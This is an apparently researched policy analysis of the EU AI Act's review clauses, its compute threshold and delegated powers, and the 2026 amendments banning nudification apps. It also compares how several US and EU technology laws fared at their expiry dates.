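| The whole Act | 2 August 2029 | Every four years | How enforcement is organised, and whether the EU needs an AI agency |
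| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | No | How enforcement has worked in the first years |

The 2028 report on scope and supervision must cover in particular the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states have imposed, the technical standards available and the number of companies entering the market. These topics are mostly administrative, and none directly concerns what AI systems can now do. Article 112 does require the Commission to consider developments in technology when it proposes amendments. It also requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk levels, but sets no deadline.

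None of these reviews changes the law by itself. The full evaluation must include a proposal for amendments "where appropriate", and the Commission decides whether one is appropriate. The full evaluation and the energy report are the only ones Article 112 requires the Commission to publish. The yearly findings go to Parliament and the Council.

If the Commission misses a review date, the EU treaties allow Parliament, the Council or a member state to take it to court for failing to act. Sweden did this after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The EU's General Court ruled in Sweden's favour in 2015, and the Commission adopted criteria for biocides in 2017. The case shows that a duty with a deadline can be enforced, although the remedy took about as long as a full review cycle under the AI Act.

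The 2026 amendments made the first big report less useful, because they postponed the high-risk duties but left the review dates unchanged. Under the original timetable, the Commission would have had two years of experience with the duties for Annex III uses before reporting in August 2028, but now it will have eight months. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start to apply on the day the report is due. The Commission will therefore have little evidence of how the high-risk rules work in practice when it reports, and still not much at the full evaluation a year later.

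### Who can change what

If a review finds a problem, how quickly it can be fixed depends on which part of the Act is out of date. The Commission can change some parts by delegated act, while others need a new law.

| Part of the Act | How it can change | Next scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within existing areas | Delegated act (Article 7) | Yearly |
| New high-risk areas | Legislation | August 2028 |
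| Banned practices | Legislation | Yearly |
| Systems with special transparency duties | Legislation | August 2028 |
| The 10²⁵ threshold for general-purpose models | Delegated act (Article 51(3)) | None of its own, so August 2029 with the whole Act |
| Criteria for designating individual models as a systemic risk | Delegated act (Article 52(4)) | None of its own, so August 2029 with the whole Act |

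Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use within one of these areas if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection.

If employers started using AI agents to negotiate pay with their staff, the Commission could probably add this use to the high-risk list without new legislation, because employment is already one of the list's eight areas. AI companions that lonely people confide in don't obviously belong to any of those areas, so treating them as high-risk would probably require legislation, however serious the harm.

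A delegated act is quicker than a new law because it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council blocks it. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members, not only those who vote, and the Council can block it with a qualified majority of the member states.

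Banned practices, by contrast, are reviewed most often but changed by the slowest method, legislation. This is defensible, since a ban is the Act's most severe measure and elected legislators should probably decide on it. Legislation can also move fairly quickly when there is enough political will. In the amending law of July 2026, Parliament and the Council added two bans, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

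### The threshold for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is the number most likely to go out of date, but it has no review date of its own. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend it by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

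Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and could not rule out another 22. Its list runs only to about mid-2025, so the total today must be higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

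These figures are only a rough guide to how many models the EU rules cover. Epoch AI counted models worldwide, including some that may not be on sale in Europe, and did not count variants of the same model separately. Many developers don't disclose their training computation, so Epoch AI often estimated it from test scores. For models with known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, could therefore be below the threshold. An official list would be better evidence, and *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish one and keep it up to date.

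The Commission has apparently not changed the threshold. The official text still had 10²⁵ after the July 2026 amendments, and there is no sign of a delegated act since. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note from that February, which listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year. The Commission had moved other items down the list, including the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, it had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

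It is harder to say which way the threshold should move. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now. But better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same computation. If the purpose is to catch models that could do serious harm, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today deserves more attention than one from 2023, which is an argument for keeping the threshold or even lowering it.

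Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would put most of the models on Epoch AI's list below it. Of the 25 for which Epoch AI gave a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above that level, and it called the Opus estimate speculative. In a separate study of future model counts, Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use such thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The Act's definition favours raising it, but the Commission would need to be confident that it could identify dangerous models below the new threshold.

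Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not count. These case-by-case decisions make an outdated threshold less harmful, but who has to act still depends on which side of the threshold a model falls. The extra duties apply to a model above it unless the provider makes a successful case, and they generally don't apply to a model below it until someone shows that it is just as capable.

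A new number might not be enough, because the unit is also becoming outdated, as MTOPS did for computers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the threshold does not count inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer can get better results from a smaller model by letting it work for longer. The same work cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified this as one of four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after its initial training.

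Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could probably use this power to give more weight to tests of what a model can do. It is less clear whether it could also count computation used for inference, because the presumption refers to computation used for training. Replacing training computation altogether as the measure might require legislation.

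### How the Commission's power renews itself

Under Article 97, the Commission's five-year power to make these changes renews automatically in August 2029 unless Parliament or the Council objects by the start of May. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this arrangement and added two powers that run for five years from 27 July 2026. One lets the Commission limit duties for high-risk products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard. The other lets it update the categories used to authorise the bodies that check high-risk systems. The deadline for objecting to the renewal of these two powers is in late April 2031. The powers over high-risk uses and the 10²⁵ threshold keep the August 2029 renewal date.

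The 2029 deadline for objections falls close to the European elections due in June that year. Parliament usually stops holding full sessions in late April before an election, so members who want to object will probably have to do so in the last busy weeks of the term. They will have the Commission's report on how it has used the power, but perhaps not the full evaluation of the Act, which is due three months after the deadline.

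Tacit extension still suits this kind of power. If the power expired by default, a crowded parliamentary calendar could leave the Commission unable to update Annex III or the threshold. Parliament and the Council can also revoke any of the powers at other times, so missing the deadline does not commit them to another five years. The weakness is that nobody has to consider whether the Commission has used the power enough, so a Commission that never changed the threshold would still keep its authority to do so.

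### When does the yearly review end?

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess the bans and the high-risk uses each year "until the end of the period of the delegation of power" in Article 97. It is hard to explain why the yearly review is tied to that power, and the wording does not specify whether the period includes extensions.

On a narrow reading, the period is the original five years, so the yearly review ends in August 2029 even if the Commission keeps its power. A broader reading includes any extensions, so the review continues for as long as the power does. The Act's preamble supports the broader reading, since it calls for a yearly assessment and mentions no end date. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 97 has also had two terms, one ending in 2029 and the other in 2031, and the text does not specify which one applies to the review. The term ending in 2029 is the more natural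 choice because it covers the power to amend Annex III.

Even under the broader reading, the yearly duty to supply evidence would end if Parliament or the Council ended the delegation. Legislators would then need regular evidence more than before, because only legislation could change which uses count as high-risk. The four-yearly reports would continue.

The link makes even less sense for the banned practices, which the Commission cannot change by delegated act. Perhaps the drafters thought of the yearly review mainly as preparation for delegated acts on Annex III and added the bans to it without adjusting the end date. Parliament and the Council could have fixed this when they rewrote Article 97 in 2026, by giving the yearly review its own end date or none, but they left Article 112 unchanged.

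### Systems already on the market

Even an up-to-date rule may not reach older systems, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that predate the main duties, though the bans still apply to them. The exemption covers a type and model of system rather than individual copies. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending law, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the cut-off date can keep selling others of the same type and model without any new certification. A company that sold a hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 could still be selling the same design in 2032.

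Postponing the duties also moved the cut-off date for the exemption. Systems for Annex III uses now qualify if they reach the market before 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than under the original Act. Providers have a reason to launch before that date and to avoid major design changes afterwards, which could discourage safety improvements. Many systems will probably lose the exemption anyway because AI products change often, but how many depends largely on how strictly regulators interpret a "significant" change.

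General-purpose models get a fixed delay instead. According to European Commission guidance, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This type of exemption is less of a problem for oversight because it ends whether or not the developer changes the model.

### The code of practice

Article 111 determines when providers of general-purpose models must comply, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to do so. Although the code is voluntary, it is important because these models have no official technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any.

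The code has the shortest review cycle for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027 if the two years run from publication. The Act only requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate", so the two-year interval is the Commission's own commitment. The AI Office can also issue guidance on how to interpret the code, or update it sooner if the technology or its risks change.

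An update to the code does not automatically bind the companies that signed the earlier version. The AI Office will send them the new text and invite them to sign it, and they can withdraw from the code at any time. A company that dislikes a stricter test for dangerous capabilities could decline the update. It would still have to comply with the Act, but it could try to show compliance by other means. The AI Office would then have to judge whether those means were adequate.

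This gives companies some influence over revisions, since the AI Office will want most of them to sign. But the code can change without a delegated act or a vote in Parliament, and it contains much of the detail that is likely to go out of date, such as how developers should evaluate models and when they should report incidents. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code and make it generally valid across the EU. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate, so companies that rely on an old version will at least have public notice if the Commission finds that it no longer covers the Act's duties.

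## What did the first annual review of the EU AI Act change?

The European Commission's first annual review of the AI Act led to no amendment. The Commission identified one possible gap in the list of banned practices, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But Parliament and the Council had agreed to ban those systems thirteen days before the review came out.

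The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed its first deadline, August 2025.

### What the Commission looked at

The AI Office first consulted the member states at four meetings of national officials in May and June 2025. Most of the states at the meeting on banned practices saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Seven wrote that they saw no need to change the list of high-risk uses either. At the time of the first meetings, the bans had applied for just over three months and no authority could yet enforce them.

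A public consultation followed from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. It was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, but included a few questions about whether the two lists needed changing. Just over 10 percent of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20 percent proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the figures are weak evidence of how many respondents actually were.

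The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The database uses AI to collect reports of harm, mainly from the news. Officials set aside almost half of the incidents because the Act did not apply to them or other EU laws covered them. They set aside others because the Act's rules on products or transparency would probably deal with them, or because nobody had yet been harmed.

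That left about 30 percent, or roughly 1,100 incidents, to examine more closely. Around two thirds of these involved banned practices or practices that might deserve a ban, and the rest fell within the Act's high-risk areas. The database entries were often too short to classify with confidence, so the Commission mostly reported its results in phrases such as "a considerable number", which outsiders can't easily check.

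This is a reasonable way to find harms that have already made the news, but the incident data were almost a year old when the report came out. The length of tasks that leading models can complete would have more than tripled over that period if it doubled every seven months, the rate METR measured.

### One gap and a long list to monitor

The Act already banned systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. The Commission concluded that those bans did not cover "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image. These apps harm their victims without manipulating them. The Commission called this a "potential regulatory gap" but did not propose a new ban.

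The Commission put off decisions on nearly everything else it considered serious. The subjects it chose to monitor included emotion recognition in migration control, addictive design, AI-assisted scams, debt collection and political disinformation. One member state had suggested banning AI systems designed to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, but flagged it for monitoring too.

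Companion and self-help chatbots came up repeatedly. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots not covered by medical device rules should count as high-risk, because bad advice could harm users' mental health. The Commission accepted that most of them did not fit any use on the high-risk list. It pointed to other protections, such as the ban on manipulation and the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, and planned to monitor the chatbots "in the coming years".

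The yearly review was badly suited to this problem because the Commission treated the eight high-risk areas as out of scope until their own review in August 2028. Officials could therefore record that a popular new product fitted none of the areas without having to consider adding a new one. They were free to consider it anyway, but the schedule gave them a reason to wait.

The Commission's main explanation for doing so little was lack of experience. The bans were recent, the high-risk duties had not started and the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were unfinished. That is a good reason not to judge whether the existing rules work, but a weaker one for not judging whether the lists omit something harmful. The Commission needed no enforcement experience to find the gap on sexual deepfakes, because it did so by comparing reported incidents with the wording of the Act.

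Some legislators had hoped the Commission would do more. The day before the report's date, Euronews (2026) quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that "legislative processes are much slower than innovation". He cited the Commission's power to add risky technologies to the Act as one way to cope, but the Commission's report proposed no additions.

### Where the two new bans came from

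The bans came from the Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026. The Commission had proposed that law mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, and its proposal did not include the bans.

| Date | Annual review | Amending law |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Consultations, and the end of the incident data | |
| August 2025 | First review due | |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commission's proposal, without the bans |
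| January 2026 | | 57 members of Parliament ask for a ban |
| 11 February 2026 | | A Council document contains French and Spanish texts for a ban |
| 10 and 11 March 2026 | Commission confirms that the Act does not cover sexual deepfakes | Council and Parliament negotiators add a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | | Political agreement |
| 20 May 2026 | Report | |
| 27 July 2026 | | Law enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | | Bans start to apply |

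In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature, and users of the social network X soon used it to digitally undress real women and girls in pictures. The nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The scandal prompted 57 members of the European Parliament, from parties ranging from the centre-right to the far left, to call for a ban on AI nudity apps under the AI Act, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported on 15 January.

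France and Spain then took up the idea in the Council. Stieffatre, in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*, linked their proposals directly to Grok. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects national positions from late February. In it, Ireland supported a ban, while Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the law. Finland objected that adding bans would push adoption "ever closer to the start of August 2026", when the high-risk duties were due to begin.

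The Council's presidency circulated a list of changes on 6 March that still had no ban on AI nudification apps. The Council added one four days later. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole law without it, according to The Next Web. Parliament's lead negotiators had also left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. On 11 March, they agreed to include one.

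The annual review may have helped indirectly. In March the Commission told members of Parliament that it had examined whether the Act banned such systems and had "concluded that they would not" be covered, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). The May report contains the same conclusion, so the reply probably drew on work for the review. The reply also settled whether existing law already covered the apps, which a Slovak member had asked at a hearing in January.

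The pressure for the ban came from Grok, though the Commission's reply probably made the ban harder to oppose. The Next Web credited the reply with supplying the political impetus, but France and Spain had proposed their texts a month earlier, and the Council added the ban the day before the reply became news.

The preamble to the amending law gives a similar impression. It mentions the duty to keep the list of bans under review, then justifies the new bans by the "deployment and widespread use" of the systems since 2024. It does not cite the Commission's report, which did not yet exist when negotiators reached their agreement.

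### What a punctual review could have done

The Commission had the evidence for its main finding before the scandal. The incident data that revealed the gap ended in May 2025, and several respondents to the consultation that summer also raised AI-generated nude images. A report in August 2025 could have identified the problem three months before the Commission proposed the amending law and four months before xAI updated Grok.

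Legislators might still have ignored a published finding. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, recalled that member states saw bans as "almost toxic" and that only a massive scandal across several countries would have made them consider this one. Andrews quoted her in January 2026 in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. Her remarks fit what most governments had told the AI Office the previous May. Even so, a finding would have answered the legal question in advance and given the negotiators more time to draft the ban.

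EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, criticizes the rushed drafting and argues that the legislators used "the wrong process" because Article 112 already provided a legitimate one. But an Article 112 assessment cannot add a ban by itself, and if the Commission had waited until May 2026 to propose legislation, the bans would almost certainly not have applied by December. The paper makes a stronger argument about scrutiny, complaining that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and did not produce a robust impact assessment for the amending law as a whole.

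The legislators' final wording may age fairly well. It bars providers from selling a system designed to make the prohibited material. It also bars them from selling a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. According to the preamble, adequate measures match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The required protection can therefore rise as safety techniques improve, without an amendment or a review.

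### The start date that made legislators act

The same law postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

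Under the original Act, the first set of duties would have started automatically on 2 August, so delaying them required a new law before then. This put the institutions under time pressure. According to a Council of the European Union discussion paper, the Council's Danish presidency asked governments for a first opinion on the delay "given the urgency", while national analysis was probably still under way. The final law entered into force three days after publication, also on grounds of urgency, and six days before the duties would have begun.

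The legislators amended the Act a little over eight months after the Commission proposed the change. The annual review took just over a year from its first consultation meeting to its report, even though it required no votes and changed no rules. The main difference was what would happen if nobody acted. A late review left the Commission with an overdue report, while a late amendment would have left companies with legal duties but no agreed standards for meeting them, and some governments with no authority ready to enforce the rules.

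Those governments were behind schedule themselves, so they had a direct interest in the delay, and they voted on it in the Council. The need for a new law should have protected the duties, but it gave little protection here because the companies that wanted more time had these governments as allies.

The automatic start date does not explain the whole difference in speed. The high-risk duties would have imposed costs on companies that knew they would be affected and could lobby, whereas the annual review dealt with possible harms to people who mostly did not know they would be victims. Legislators also moved quickly on sexual deepfakes after a scandal, although no date in the Act required them to address the subject.

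The deadline also gave bargaining power to anyone who could delay the law, which led to both a new ban and a new exemption. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia used that power to get the ban. Germany also pressed for looser treatment of industrial AI, according to EDRi, and the final law moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk system and into separate product rules.

But the start date did little to improve the high-risk rules. It was meant to get everyone ready by August 2026 but failed, and it then forced legislators to make a decision about timing. They changed some of the duties and definitions but left the list of high-risk uses in Annex III unchanged. They had no more reason than before to consider companion chatbots.

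### Fixed dates or a trigger

The European Commission had proposed a more flexible start, with the duties for Annex III uses applying six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have applied from 2 December 2027. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials, described this final date as a safeguard that also made the timetable predictable.

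This was a sunrise clause of the kind Frazier proposes, with a fixed latest start date. But companies would have had only six months' notice of an early start, and the Commission would have come under pressure to withhold its confirmation.

Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates, as did Parliament, which wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament press release on its position. The final law fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed. This gave companies certainty, but the public lost the chance that the duties would start sooner if the standards were ready.

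The new dates are less certain if people expect legislators to move them again. EDRi warned that industry now had a clear signal that it could attack obligations while governments were still implementing them. If another postponement took as long to pass as the last one, it would have to be proposed by about the end of March 2027. Waiting for another postponement would be risky for a company, but a company that prepared on time for August 2026 has already paid for compliance sixteen months early.

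Other dates in the Act changed less. The duty to mark AI-generated content still started on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Parliament wanted to give providers of older systems three extra months, the Council wanted six, and they compromised on four. There may have been less pressure for a long delay because work on a code of practice for marking content was already under way.

The two new bans also started on time, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed on 2 December. Enforcement may take longer in some countries, because the legal duty begins automatically on the start date but the officials who enforce it still have to be appointed. In the previous week, 81 members of Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification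 tools takes effect* (2026).

### The 2026 assessment

The Commission wrote in its May report that its next assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings. It does not appear to have published them by early December. A few weeks of the year remained, but a report in that time would have come much faster than the first one.

The second assessment should be more useful in some respects. The Commission planned to collect evidence more systematically with national authorities and to pay particular attention to the subjects it had flagged. Officials could also examine the Grok scandal and other incidents from after May 2025, along with a further year and a half of companion chatbot use. If they again conclude only that chatbots need monitoring, they will find it harder to cite a lack of evidence about harm as the reason.

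Because of the postponement, they will still be able to cite a lack of experience with the high-risk rules. Neither the 2026 assessment nor the 2027 one can include evidence of how the duties for Annex III uses work in practice. If the yearly reviews end in August 2029, as a narrow reading of Article 112 implies, the Commission will have time for only one or two reviews that include such evidence.

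## What happens when technology laws reach their expiry dates?

When a law reaches its expiry date, legislators can revise it, extend it unchanged or let it lapse, and they have done all three with some laws. If it lapses, inspections can stop and companies can lose legal protection until it is renewed. Missing an expiry date can therefore do more harm than missing a deadline under the EU's review clauses, which kept the AI Act in force however late the Commission was.

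### Chemical plants without inspectors

Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006 to protect plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Plants had to report their dangerous chemicals to the Department of Homeland Security, and high-risk plants had to follow a security plan and admit inspectors. The first authorization lasted three years. In 2014 Congress revised the programme, adding whistleblower protection and a faster way to approve security plans. Later extensions mainly postponed the programme's expiry date.

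In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) for another two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), a motion to take up the House bill failed in the Senate on 26 July, shortly before the recess, and the programme ended two days later. The Press Herald reported that Senator Rand Paul had objected, arguing that such rules favour big businesses by keeping new companies out of the market. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quoted two chemical trade groups urging the Senate to renew the rules.

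The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, lost nearly all of its authority over about 3,300 high-risk plants. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency can no longer inspect plants, make them report their chemicals or require them to carry out their security plans. It also stopped checking prospective employees for links to extremist groups. It had been vetting about 300 names a day.

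The gap has lasted more than three years. The regulations were still in the federal code at the end of 2024, according to J. J. Keller's *What happened to CFATS (Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards) at 6 CFR 27?* (2024), but nobody could enforce them. CISA has since archived its page on the lapse, and there is no sign that Congress has restored the programme.

Almost nobody in Congress had voted to end the chemical security rules, which lapsed almost entirely because expiry was the default. How much damage this has done is hard to tell. Homeland Security had credited the programme with a rise of almost 60 percent in plants' security measures. Some plants have probably kept those measures, since CISA encourages them to and offers voluntary help, but the duty to report also lapsed, so officials can no longer check. A lapsed law on AI incident reporting would create the same problem,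 because officials would stop receiving the reports that could justify restoring it.

### Legal cover for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages but does not require companies to tell the government and one another about signs of a cyberattack, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. In return, companies get protection from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, and the public cannot obtain what they share through freedom of information requests. Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025.

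- **12 November 2025:** After a gap of six weeks, Congress extended the law to 30 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, confirmed that nothing else in it changed.
- **3 February 2026:** After a second gap, of four days, the president signed a spending law that extended it to 30 September, as Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) recorded. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* found no substantive changes this time either.
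- **September 2026:** Another stopgap spending measure moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Companies could still share information during the gaps, but without the law's protections. The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helps companies that shared anyway, but a company lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to share could not have counted on it. Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients to prepare for another lapse. Any fall in sharing would be hard to measure, because nobody outside a company sees the warnings it decides not to send.

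Hardly anyone seems to want the law to end. The White House has asked for a ten-year renewal, and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that a long renewal include a provision on speech. A short extension lets Congress avoid both a lapse and a decision about his provision.

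As a result, the 2015 text has had four expiry dates in fifteen months. Legislators have spent time on each deadline, but none has made them consider whether the law still suits the attacks companies face.

### Permission to scan private messages

The EU has had two gaps in its rules on scanning messages for child sexual abuse, and companies reacted very differently to each. EU privacy law generally forbids services from inspecting private communications. Until December 2020 the ban did not cover messaging apps or webmail, and some providers scanned messages voluntarily. A change in definitions then extended the ban to those services before Parliament and the Council had agreed on an exemption.

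Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, while some other companies carried on. Reports of abuse from EU accounts fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety* by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images and campaigns for a permanent law. Legislators finally adopted the temporary exemption in July 2021. In 2024 they extended it to 3 April 2026 because they had still not agreed on the permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022.

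In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption by two years. Parliament wanted a shorter extension, to August 2027, and tighter limits on what companies could scan. It adopted that position in March by 458 votes to 103, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Talks with the Council failed. Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption expired a week later.

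This time the big companies kept scanning for child sexual abuse material. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the day after the exemption ended that they would continue, according to Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning*, wrote that this put them at greater risk of legal challenges. In June the German federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, and Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, concluded that the lapse had not changed this.

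The German figures cover one country and less than three months, but they are a useful check on the IWF's warning that the 2026 gap could repeat the drop of 2020. The legal uncertainty was similar both times, and the main difference was that Facebook's owner, Meta, chose to continue in 2026. The outcome of a lapse can therefore depend on a few companies' willingness to take a legal risk, which legislators can't know in advance. AI developers are also few, and some might go on testing their models after a testing law lapsed, but testing could still drop sharply if one large developer stopped.

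The gap ended on 31 July 2026, after almost four months, when the exemption returned in a narrower form. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), it no longer covers messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so companies can't read it in transit. They could in principle scan it on the user's phone before encryption, but the words "will be" seem to rule out using the exemption for that. Parliament added the exclusion on 9 July, according to its *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

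In a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026), France accepted the text so that reporting could resume, but complained that the exclusion was very broad and pre-empted an expert group on encryption due to report in November. The gap gave Parliament leverage it had lacked in March, but Parliament did not get the earlier end date. The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028, as the Commission had proposed.

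The technology has also changed since 2021. Companies find known abuse images by comparing *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, with those in a database. The IWF points out that generative AI can produce abuse images that are in no database, so companies need software that recognises unfamiliar material. The exemption allows such software if a person confirms each new image before the company reports it.

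The Commission must report on how the exemption is working, including whether better technology has reduced false alarms. But the report is not due until the end of January 2028, about two months before the exemption expires. The Commission made its last proposal three and a half months before a deadline, and legislators still missed the deadline. Unless the report comes early, legislators will probably have to negotiate the next extension without it.

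### Surveillance powers and the price of renewal

Section 702, the US power to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, is better evidence that expiry dates can produce reform. Agencies don't need a warrant for each target, and they inevitably collect some messages to and from Americans. Much of the argument over Section 702 is about when the FBI may search that material for a particular American.

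| Renewal | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | None except the date |
| January 2018 | Formal procedures for searches about Americans, and a court order before the FBI reads the results in certain criminal cases |
| April 2024 | A ban on most FBI searches intended only to find evidence of a crime, approval by a supervisor or lawyer for searches about Americans, and more audits; but more kinds of companies must help with surveillance |
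| April 2026, twice | None except the date |

The 2018 court order applied to so few searches that it made little practical difference. The 2024 changes mattered more. They followed declassified court opinions showing that FBI staff had repeatedly searched for Americans, including protesters, without proper grounds. The scandal prompted legislators to act when the power came up for renewal. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress also extended the power for only two years, so that legislators would debate it again soon.

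The deadline for renewing surveillance powers under FISA returned in April 2026. Republican leaders in the House failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, so they settled for a ten-day extension, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year bill by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reported that the bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements for searches about Americans. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate declined to take up the bill and passed another short extension. The House agreed to the extension hours before the deadline, according to Michigan Public (2026).

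That extension expired at the end of 12 June. Democrats had withdrawn their support after the president chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies. CBS News said the choice had complicated the renewal. The immediate reason for the lapse had little to do with how the power worked or whether the technology had changed.

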